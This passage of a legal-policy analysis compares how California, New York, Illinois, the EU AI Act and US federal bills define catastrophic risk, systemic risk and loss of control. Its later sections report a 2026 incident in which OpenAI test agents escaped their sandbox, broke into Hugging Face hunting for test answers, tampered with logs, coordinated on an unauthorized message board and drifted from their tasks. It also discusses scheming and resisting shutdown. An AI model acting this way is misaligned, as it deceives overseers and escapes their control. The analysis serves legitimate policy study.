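Supporters in New York and Illinois also named specific kinds of harm. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* lists automated crime and biological weapons, and cites OpenAI's finding that its latest model was "on the cusp" of helping novices reproduce a known biological threat. In Illinois, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said the harms were not theoretical. His examples, reported in WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), were an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and the use of AI to attack a water utility. Such a shooting would not meet his bill's definition, however many people died, because a gun is not a CBRN weapon and the killer is human. The attack on the utility would meet it only if the AI had acted without meaningful supervision and done far more damage.

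Nobody involved appears to have explained publicly why the number should be 50. California's legislative findings mention neither threshold. The committee's list of recent amendments to SB 53 covers those that narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents, so it omits the change from 100 to 50, and the committee's discussion of the definition gives the new figure without comment. The lower number may have been a concession to supporters after the range of causes was narrowed, but that is a guess.

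The later texts' agreement on 50 does not fill this gap, because they copied the number rather than reaching it independently. New York took it from California after its governor insisted on matching the California law, and the Illinois bill and the FRONTIER Act followed. One practical reason to copy was that a shared definition works almost like a national standard, since Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20% of the country's population but 40% of its AI market.

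The 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway is a decent argument for a threshold of 50. The Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin, a nerve agent, killing 13 people and severely injuring about 50. It is the best-known chemical attack by a terrorist group, and a law about AI and chemical weapons ought to cover a repeat of it. Such an attack would probably meet a threshold of more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined, but might well fall short of 100.

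### What the numbers imply

Pairing $1 billion with 50 lives implies a value of $20 million per life. The earlier drafts paired $1 billion with 100 people, which implied $10 million.

Federal agencies use an official figure, the value of a statistical life, to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The Department of Transportation put it at $13.7 million for 2024. The figure is based on what people would pay to reduce a small risk of death, not on the price of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, $1 billion corresponds to 73 lives, so the drafts gave lives a little less weight relative to property than the department does, and the final laws give them rather more.

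Serious injuries change the comparison much more. For road and similar accidents, the department values an injury classed as serious, but not severe or critical, at 10.5% of a life, or about $1.4 million. An incident with 51 such injuries and no deaths would meet the threshold in SB 53. Because the law does not combine injuries with property damage, it can exclude incidents that do far more harm.

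| Incident | Harm at the department's values | Over a threshold in SB 53? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51 serious injuries | $73 million | Yes |
| 51 deaths | $699 million | Yes |
| $1.1 billion in property damage | $1.1 billion | Yes |
| 40 deaths and $900 million in property damage | $1.45 billion | No |

The ratio has limited meaning because the thresholds decide which events deserve a special law, not how much anyone is compensated. Legislators might reasonably worry more about deaths than about property, since insurance can pay to replace a building. Leaving out the incident in the last row is harder to defend when the law covers one that does a twentieth of the harm. A drafter could fix this with a combined threshold, for example by counting each death as $20 million toward the $1 billion. This would make the law slightly more complicated, but no more than the list of causes already does.

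### Hard cases

The faulty drug-dosing system described earlier, which kills 2,000 hospital patients, would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, even though the deaths are 40 times the threshold. The model has not helped with a weapon or evaded anyone's control. Nor has it done anything that would be murder if a human did it, because murder generally requires an intention to kill or something close to it. A careless pharmacist might be guilty of manslaughter, but manslaughter is not on the law's list. The law's opening findings mention "malfunctions", but its definition covers only those that resemble a listed crime or in which the model evades control.

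Suppose an unsupervised model carried out 40 separate attacks on hospitals over several months, at a total cost of $3 billion. The harm would not be catastrophic in California's sense. A cyberattack is a listed cause and the total is well over $1 billion, but the law counts one incident at a time, and the average attack cost $75 million. Under the July draft, a prosecutor could have called the attacks a "course of conduct" and added up their costs. Legislators removed that phrase, and a court would probably notice the change.

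If the model had instead done the same damage with a single piece of malicious code that spread from hospital to hospital, courts would have good reason to treat it as one incident. The NotPetya attack of 2017 worked roughly like this, spreading from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and causing about $10 billion in damage. Whether the damage counts as one incident or several also matters less before an attack than afterward, because the definition requires only a foreseeable risk. A developer who discovers that its model can break into 40 hospitals unaided should probably foresee that it could do $1 billion of damage at once.

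A model that defrauds a million people of $2,000 each takes $2 billion. SB 53 lists theft by false pretense, and the stolen money counts as property. If the model ran the fraud by itself over a few days, this is probably a catastrophic risk, although a defense lawyer would argue that each deception was a separate incident. That argument would get stronger the longer the fraud lasted. If human criminals were supervising the model, the fraud would not count, even though the victims would lose the same amount. Most of them would recover from the loss in either case, unlike the hospital patients.

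The case is closer when the information is partly public. A group might make a dangerous pathogen using methods from published papers, except for one step that keeps failing until a model explains how to fix it. The exclusion covers information that people can find elsewhere in substantially similar form, so it does not cover the missing step. If the group could not have succeeded without that step, the model materially contributed, and the risk counts provided the help was at an expert's level. The answer would be less certain if the model had only collected the published methods into clear instructions, because each fact would be public but the instructions might not exist in a similar form anywhere else. The Assembly committee's reasoning supports counting such instructions, because the committee identified the ability to bring scattered information together as what makes a model more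 dangerous than a search engine.

A stock market fall does not count toward the $1 billion threshold, however large the fall and whatever the model did. Without this exclusion, the law would be almost unworkable, because a company worth $2 trillion loses $1 billion in value whenever its shares fall by 0.05%, which happens on most trading days. The exclusion applies only to equity, so the loss could still count if a model stole bonds or cryptocurrency.

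SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal use. If the U.S. military used a frontier model to choose targets for a lawful airstrike that killed 200 people, that would not count as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion does not cover state police, foreign armies or unlawful federal operations. It is harder to apply if the military's mission is lawful but the model stops obeying its operators and attacks something else. The government's activity might still be lawful, but the risk would come from the loss of control over the model. The better reading is that the exclusion does not protect the developer in that case, since otherwise selling a model to the Pentagon would put much of the model's danger outside the law.

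Families have sued AI companies over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. Even if 60 people had died after using the same model, their deaths would not meet the definition, because they would not have happened in a single incident and because encouraging suicide is a different crime in California from murder or assault. Under the first version of New York's RAISE Act, such deaths might have counted once they reached 100, because that bill had no single-incident rule and covered many more crimes. Switching to California's text made New York's law more specific, but it also removed a way of counting deaths that occur one at a time.

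California's definition is least useful for addressing a slow loss of human influence. Suppose governments and companies hand over one decision after another to AI systems that do what their users ask, until people can no longer take those decisions back. This is close to the accumulative route that Kasirzadeh describes. It involves no single incident, nobody has to die, and the systems don't commit crimes or evade anyone's control. If the loss were permanent and drastic enough, Bostrom and Ord would call it an existential catastrophe. It would not qualify as a catastrophic risk under California's definition, even if the death and dollar thresholds were lower.

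## Systemic risk in European Union law

European law can cover a slow loss of human influence more easily than American law can. The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act depend on "systemic risk". The term can cover damage to elections or to people's rights, which the American definitions leave out, and it does not require deaths, a minimum cost or a single incident. Because it is so broad, developers will often find it hard to tell which harms they have to prevent.

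### How the term entered the Act

When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its draft had no rules for general-purpose models. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk, banning a few and setting strict requirements for others, such as software that screens job applicants. A model like the one behind ChatGPT does not fit that scheme, because its developer sells it for thousands of uses. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added requirements for "foundation models" to its version of the bill in June 2023.

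Those duties nearly disappeared in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany did not want to burden their promising AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. In December negotiators settled on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for models "with systemic risk". They left most of the detail to a code of practice.

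The AI Act does not explain why it uses the term "systemic risk", but EU law had used it before. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, the largest online platforms must assess "systemic risks" such as illegal content and harm to elections, minors or fundamental rights. Reusing the term probably also helped the negotiators agree, since it was broad enough for both those who feared biological weapons and those who feared disinformation.

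The term "systemic risk" is older and narrower in finance, where a risk is systemic if the failure of one institution can bring down others. When the bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, a fund that held its debt could not repay investors in full. Investors then pulled money out of similar funds, and companies that borrowed from those funds struggled to pay their bills. A $10 billion loss that falls only on a bank's own shareholders is not a systemic failure.

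AI is better compared to another way trouble spreads in finance, when many banks hold the same bad asset. If 5,000 products rely on one model, a flaw in it can appear in all of them on the same day. The comparison works less well for nerve agents, because one group could make one with a single copy of a model, and the harm would not spread from company to company. Yet help with such weapons is among the first things European officials mean by systemic risk.

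### The definition, clause by clause

The Act defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be (European Commission, *Article 3*). A 1-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic can therefore be a serious risk in Europe, whereas California's word "material" leaves it unclear whether such a chance would count. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the longer definition of systemic risk, which has four parts.

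A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a harm that an ordinary chatbot could cause does not qualify. Because the most advanced models keep improving, a model that met this standard in 2024 may not meet it in 2026, even if it is no safer.

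A systemic risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market". This condition reflects the Act's main legal basis, the EU's power to regulate the internal market. Any disaster on the scale legislators had in mind, such as a pandemic, would affect trade.

That impact must result from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The word "risk" presumably means that wide use is not enough without an identified harm, although the "or" could be read as allowing it.

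Finally, the impact must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from a model's developer, to the companies that build products on the model, to those companies' customers. This part of the definition is closest to what "systemic risk" means in finance.

None of the four parts contains a number. Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, gives examples, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It also lists dangers that "international approaches" have identified, among them help with CBRN weapons, models that copy themselves, and an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city. One item repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control", which is now used in interpreting a binding law.

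Article 51 determines which models the duties cover. A model counts if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it does once training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, test results and number of users. For the models behind AI agents, the Commission has advised that autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive. It can therefore apply the duties to a capable model that took little computation to train, without waiting for legislators to change the threshold.

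### Four risks in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, sets out most of what the definition means in practice. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show by other means that they do. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

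Every signatory with a covered model must assess four risks:

- CBRN: the model makes it much easier to build or use such weapons, or makes attacks or accidents much worse;
- loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation: the model helps someone strategically distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

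Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. Samwald and colleagues list many examples, including major accidents, discrimination, privacy, economic security, concentration of power and "non-human welfare". A developer decides which of these are systemic by applying the Act's definition, and considers whether the harm would be fast, cascading or hard to reverse. A gradual and permanent transfer of decisions to AI systems could qualify, though a developer could also conclude in good faith that it does not.

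The list of compulsory risks became shorter as the drafting went on.

| Version | Risks every signatory would have to assess |
| --- | --- |
| First draft | CBRN; cyber offence; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination |
| Second draft | CBRN; cyber offence; loss of human oversight; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination |
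| Third draft | CBRN; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Final Code | The same four, plus a required search for others |

The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) invited comments on the "taxonomy of systemic risks", and the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) said that even unchanged passages could still be revised. Automated AI research became part of the loss of control category. The main dispute was over the removal of discrimination from the taxonomy in the third draft. Technology companies and their trade groups had pressed for a short list of dangers that only the most capable models pose. Digital rights groups objected that fundamental rights had become optional. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that the change was dangerous and undemocratic.

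Critics blamed lobbying, and the companies did have good access to the drafters. The companies also had a fair argument from the legal text, since weak models discriminate too, so discrimination is hard to describe as "specific" to high-impact capabilities. The final Code partly reversed the change. The third draft listed the wider risks for "potential consideration", whereas signatories to the final version must search for them and explain the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The drafters also simplified the Code, reducing the commitments for models with systemic risk from 16 in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to ten in the final safety chapter.

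### How a developer decides that a risk is acceptable

For each of the four risks, a developer divides the danger into tiers, defined mainly by what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. For biological weapons, the first tier might cover a model that repeats textbooks, the second a model that helps a trained biologist fix a failed experiment, and the third a model that guides a novice through the whole process. The developer describes in advance the safeguards that each tier would require.

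The developer then tests the model and adds a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and users can get around safeguards. For example, the third tier might begin when novices complete 20% of the laboratory steps with the model's help. If they complete 16% in the test, a developer that knows its tests tend to underestimate the model should probably treat the third tier as reached. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not go ahead until it has added safeguards and assessed the model again. For a model already on the market, that can mean restricting or recalling it.

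This resembles the promise companies made at Seoul and has the same weakness, because each developer sets its own tiers. The Code improves on that promise by requiring a signatory to justify its tiers to a regulator and to judge all its risks together as well as one at a time. For the wider risks, such as discrimination, the Code allows other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk.

Signatories must also estimate in their safety frameworks when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, giving either a range of dates or a probability distribution. They may draw on surveys or joint forecasts with competitors. They must review the framework at least once a year and send every update to the AI Office, so the office should receive regular predictions about dangerous capabilities, while the public sees at most a summary. If several companies expect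 their models to give novices serious help with pathogens by the following spring, officials have some months to prepare. The forecasts will be less useful if developers give wide ranges to avoid being wrong.

In July 2026 the AI Office and the signatories discussed "marginal risk" clauses, under which a company accepts a danger because its model adds little to what other models already make possible. The office would allow the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*.

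### Three cases in Europe and California

In the first case, a foreign government uses a frontier model to hold long, friendly conversations with ten million voters in the weeks before an election. The model adapts to each person and misleads them about the candidates. Under California's definition this is not a catastrophic risk, because nobody dies, no property is damaged and manipulating voters is not on the list of causes. In the European Union it is close to a textbook example of harmful manipulation. The European answer would change if the government had only posted millions of crude fake comments, because a weak model can write those, and the developer of a strong one could argue that the risk was not specific to its model's capabilities.

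The second case is discrimination at scale. Thousands of employers screen applicants with products built on the same model. The model marks down people over 50, and 400,000 of them lose interviews as a result. California's definition does not cover this either. In Europe, discrimination is among the examples that signatories must draw on, and the harm clearly spreads along the value chain. The obstacle is again the word "specific", since employers were using biased software long before frontier models existed. A developer could conclude that the risk is not systemic, and the AI Office would struggle to prove otherwise.

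The Act's separate rules for AI used in hiring do not depend on systemic risk. But amendments known as the AI Omnibus have postponed the rules for high-risk uses until December 2, 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Until then, the rejected applicants would have to rely mainly on ordinary discrimination and data protection law.

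In the third case, a model that helps to run a power grid makes an error and blacks out a region for 12 hours. Hospitals have generators, so nobody dies. Businesses lose €2 billion in sales, and repairs cost €50 million. The error is an accident, so it is not on California's list of causes. An unsupervised cyberattack with the same results would be on the list, but the damage would exceed $1 billion only if a court counted lost sales as property damage.

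A European developer would have to consider both the attack, which belongs under cyber offence, and the accident, which is a risk to critical infrastructure. One mistake at one utility might not be systemic, but a flaw in a model that 40 utilities use probably would be. The Code's two-day deadline for reporting a failure of critical infrastructure applies only if the disruption is "serious and irreversible", which excludes most blackouts because engineers can reverse them. The deadline for reporting serious damage to property is 15 days.

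| Case | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personalized manipulation of ten million voters | Not covered | Covered, as one of the four risks |
| 400,000 job applicants unfairly rejected | Not covered | Developer must consider it but may find it not systemic |
| Blackout by accident, no deaths | Not covered | Probably covered if the flaw could recur elsewhere |
| Blackout by unsupervised cyberattack, no deaths | Covered only above $1 billion in property damage | Covered, as cyber offence |

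### Enforcement since August 2025

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them during the first year. According to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, the Code had 29 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went well beyond the Act.

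On August 2, 2026, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted only 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models.

The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act began less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Researchers and campaigners had already urged the Commission to use them early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind that appeal, said the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). She wanted regulators to focus on the few developers of the most capable models instead of waiting for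 a disaster.

The first formal requests for information went out on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. A larger batch of requests, unrelated to catastrophic risk, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, which matter mostly to copyright holders.

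More pointed questions followed in the fall. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but her officials had learned of some from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The scientific panel helped write the questions, which covered every breach of containment and what each company had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

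The European Commission could open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. A case would probably anger President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

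A case would also test whether the Act covers models still in testing, as the escaped models were. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the escapes. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. On that reading, a developer has no duty under the Act to contain a model until containment has failed. Bloomberg's sources offered a better theory, that the escapes revealed poor risk assessment by companies that already had other models on the market. Companies that signed the Code would find it awkward to object to this theory, because the Code commits them to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

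Meanwhile, the Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the Act became the AI Omnibus, which left the definition of systemic risk unchanged. The amendments added a ban, in force since December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

### Breadth and the missing trigger

The best practical argument for the European definition is that it lets officials act without waiting for deaths. The AI Office could demand an account of the attack on Hugging Face even though it killed nobody. A definition based on casualties works poorly for harms such as a manipulated election, which may do irreversible damage without killing anyone.

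Critics who complain that the term "systemic risk" lacks a clear trigger are right about part of the law. A developer can tell fairly easily whether a model is covered by adding up its training computation, but it is much harder to tell whether a given risk is systemic. If a popular model made 50 million people slightly more distrustful of elections, nobody could look up whether the impact was "significant". California's threshold of 50 people is arbitrary, but a developer can tell whether a given number of injuries exceeds it.

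The Commission could narrow the gap with guidance, for instance by setting a number of affected people above which a developer should presume that discrimination is systemic. That would keep the breadth and make it easier to enforce. Without such guidance, developers have good reason to concentrate on the four compulsory risks, as does a regulator with 36 evaluators. When the scientific panel planned its first work in November, it chose evaluation methods, cyber risk, CBRN, loss of control, and manipulation together with "socio-technical risks". Discrimination is not listed separately, so it will have to be covered alongside other socio-technical risks.

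## Loss of control as a legal category

EU, California and US federal texts on AI all include loss of control, but they define it differently. The EU's Code of Practice applies the term when people are losing the ability to direct a model or shut it down, while under a bill before Congress it is enough for the model to pursue a goal nobody intended. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of these definitions because the models involved plainly did something their developer didn't want, but nobody was hurt.

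### From a research problem to legal language

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who could not easily interfere with a running machine had better be sure they had given it the right purpose. Later researchers explained why a machine might resist interference even if nobody had built it to protect itself. Stuart Russell, who asked the Senate for a kill switch in 2023, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them. Researchers have struggled to design a system that pursues its task effectively and still lets people shut it down.

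Legislators gradually adopted researchers' vocabulary. Biden's 2023 order mentioned models that evade human control. In 2024 a California State Assembly committee presented SB 1047 as a response to "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems", a phrase from an open letter that current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published that June. A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used the terms "loss-of-control scenario" and "scheming behavior" in its definitions, according to Congress Docket. Researchers call a model scheming if it hides its aims from the people overseeing it. China's safety framework and Andy Burnham's proposed compact also call for human control, but neither gives a legal test for when people have lost it.

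### What happened in July 2026

To test how well several of its models could hack, OpenAI ran them as agents with reduced safeguards in environments that it had tried to isolate from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, looking for answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

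METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated how the agents had behaved. Greenblatt (2026) summarized the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reporting that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, including by tampering with logs. Mission Local reported that about 700 of them joined the attack.

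Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, and the company announced its involvement two days later. One of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was.

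The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but no OpenAI customer data. OpenAI shut down the research model and called the incident a "warning shot". According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. The public therefore knows more about the agents' actions than about what OpenAI knew, although several of the laws depend on a developer's knowledge.

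### Was it a loss of control?

| Text | What counts | Harm required | The July incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | None | Strong evidence of the risk |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | A model "evading the control" of its developer or user | A material risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in property damage | Evasion, but the size of the risk is debatable |
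| SB 53, critical safety incident | "Loss of control" | Death or bodily injury | Not covered |
| SB 53, critical safety incident | Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | None, but the incident must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable; a state official said no |
| FRONTIER Act, critical safety incident | "Loss of control" | None | Probably covered |
| AI Kill Switch Act, loss-of-control scenario | Pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend | None | Probably not covered, because it happened during a test |

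The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines loss of control by whether people can still reliably direct, correct or switch off an AI system. A customer service agent that ignores an instruction is not out of control if its operator can still correct it or switch it off. By that standard, OpenAI had not completely lost control in July, because it could stop the agents once it noticed them, but it could hardly claim to have been directing them reliably. Because the Code is about assessing this risk in advance, the incident is relevant evidence even if control was only partly lost. Whether it counts as loss of control may not matter much for reporting, since the Code separately sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, according to the law firm BCLP's summary.

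California uses two different phrases. The one in its definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and AGORA's copy of the law does not explain "evading". The agents evaded OpenAI's control in any ordinary sense. Other cases are harder because of the word "or". If a criminal tricks a model into ignoring its developer's rules, the model is outside the developer's control but still obeys its user. A court would probably not count that as evasion, because the definition would then cover much of the human-directed misuse that legislators had taken out of the bill.

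SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which rules out the attack on Hugging Face. The remaining possibility is a clause on models that deceive their developers. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, break that clause into three conditions:

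- the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring;
- this happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior;
- the way it happened shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July, they thought the agents might have used every available means to solve the task, without deceiving anyone. METR's later finding about the logs makes deception much easier to argue. On the second condition, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better, since OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception or an attack on another company.

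They consider the last condition the hardest to meet, because the attack did limited financial damage and almost any improvement in a model's abilities adds some risk. That view may be too generous to OpenAI, since hundreds of agents had attacked a company without human direction and SB 53 lists an unsupervised cyberattack among the causes of catastrophe. But the law leaves the first judgment to the developer, which has little reason to conclude that its own model has made a catastrophe more likely.

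Jonathan Snow, of the governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. METR had not yet published its findings, so he lacked some of the best evidence. His office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That fairly describes what legislators wrote, but it is a weak defense of a law that left the state relying on OpenAI to volunteer the facts.

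Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He may be right, because that bill listed a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as a possible safety incident. But the bill also required that the incident demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument. The company opposed SB 1047 but has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. California sued the company over the attack in November.

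The FRONTIER Act copies most of California's definition of a critical safety incident but removes the requirement of death or injury. In the House of Representatives text, the clause reads "loss of control of such model", which the text does not define. The July incident would probably qualify. The theft of a model might also qualify, even if the thief never used it, because its developer would have lost control of it in a different sense.

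The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. If that period began with the alert on July 19, OpenAI would have had until July 22 to report. But the bill does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. If the team that saw unauthorized internet access in May knew enough for the period to begin then, the report would have been due more than a month before the attack.

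### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is time-stamped July 13, so they had not written it in response. But they did cite the break-in when they announced the bill (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026).

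The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models from running, cut off users and shut systems down completely. If the secretary of homeland security determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the secretary could order a proportionate response, from restricting the system to shutting it down. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying the order could cost it $20 million a day. Companies would also have to report covered incidents within 15 days.

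A covered incident is any of the following:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damages;
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the item about unintended conduct requires any harm. It is much broader than California's definition of catastrophic risk, because its threshold is lower than California's 50 people and it covers ordinary accidents. If the model were large enough to be covered, the faulty drug-dosing system that kills 2,000 patients would count, and a blackout that cost businesses $2 billion in sales would too, since economic damages aren't limited to property damage.

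In a loss-of-control scenario, a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples are disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, altering safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

None of these provisions contains the word "catastrophic", although the sponsors use it often. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a bill for systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Lieu's *AI is already too powerful* (2026) says the government could shut down a model that "poses a catastrophic risk". The bill's text is broader than these descriptions because officials could act on an incident that had harmed no one. It is also narrower because they could not issue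 an order against a dangerous model until an incident had occurred.

The secretary would have had difficulty finding a covered incident in the case of Anthropic's Fable, although Lieu's office presents the June restrictions on the model as another problem the bill would address. Researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, but their work would probably have counted as testing, and the model had not resisted shutdown or caused any deaths.

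The bill would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face either. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that the sponsors wanted a power to shut models down "in an incident like what happened this week". But the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack happened during a structured test of OpenAI's agents. The bill does not specify whether "outside" refers to the place, the time or the purpose of the test, so the government could reasonably argue that the test ended at the edge of OpenAI's test environment, since nobody had agreed to test anything at Hugging Face.

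OpenAI could also have argued that the research model was not covered. The bill applies to companies that make their technology available to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. OpenAI had never offered the research model to anyone. The government would have had to argue that a company that qualifies because of its commercial models is also covered for its private ones. Taken literally, the revenue rule would exempt every new model until at least the year after its release, which the sponsors surely did not intend. The secretary could fix that by rule, because the bill lets the department update its definitions of covered companies and technology, but not its definition of a covered incident. Changing the exclusion for testing would therefore probably require Congress.

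The word "goal" is also hard to apply. Lieu writes that the model "was just trying to finish its homework". If so, it was pursuing the goal OpenAI had given it by means OpenAI had forbidden, and a judge who read the word literally might find no unintended goal. The government's better evidence is that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information for the group. One wrote that it had "diverged" from its original task.

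Even a bill that covered the incident might not have helped much. OpenAI had the means to shut the agents down and began doing so on the day of its alert, without an order, but it learned of the problem too late to keep them from breaking into Hugging Face. The Kill Switch Act would require a means of shutting models down, but it contains no duty to monitor them for signs of trouble.

Excluding some tests still makes sense. Researchers deliberately put models in situations where they might resist shutdown, and if every such result allowed a federal order, developers would have an incentive to stop running these tests. California's exclusion is better because it covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". It would protect a developer that tested whether its model would sabotage a shutdown, but not one whose hacking test reached another company's computers.

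Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that the "AI Kill Switch" bill had to pass in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Congress has not passed it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar responded more drastically to the July incident, announcing a bill on September 3 to ban artificial superintelligence. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quoted messages between OpenAI's agents, including "We should obey collective". Sanders wanted to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control".

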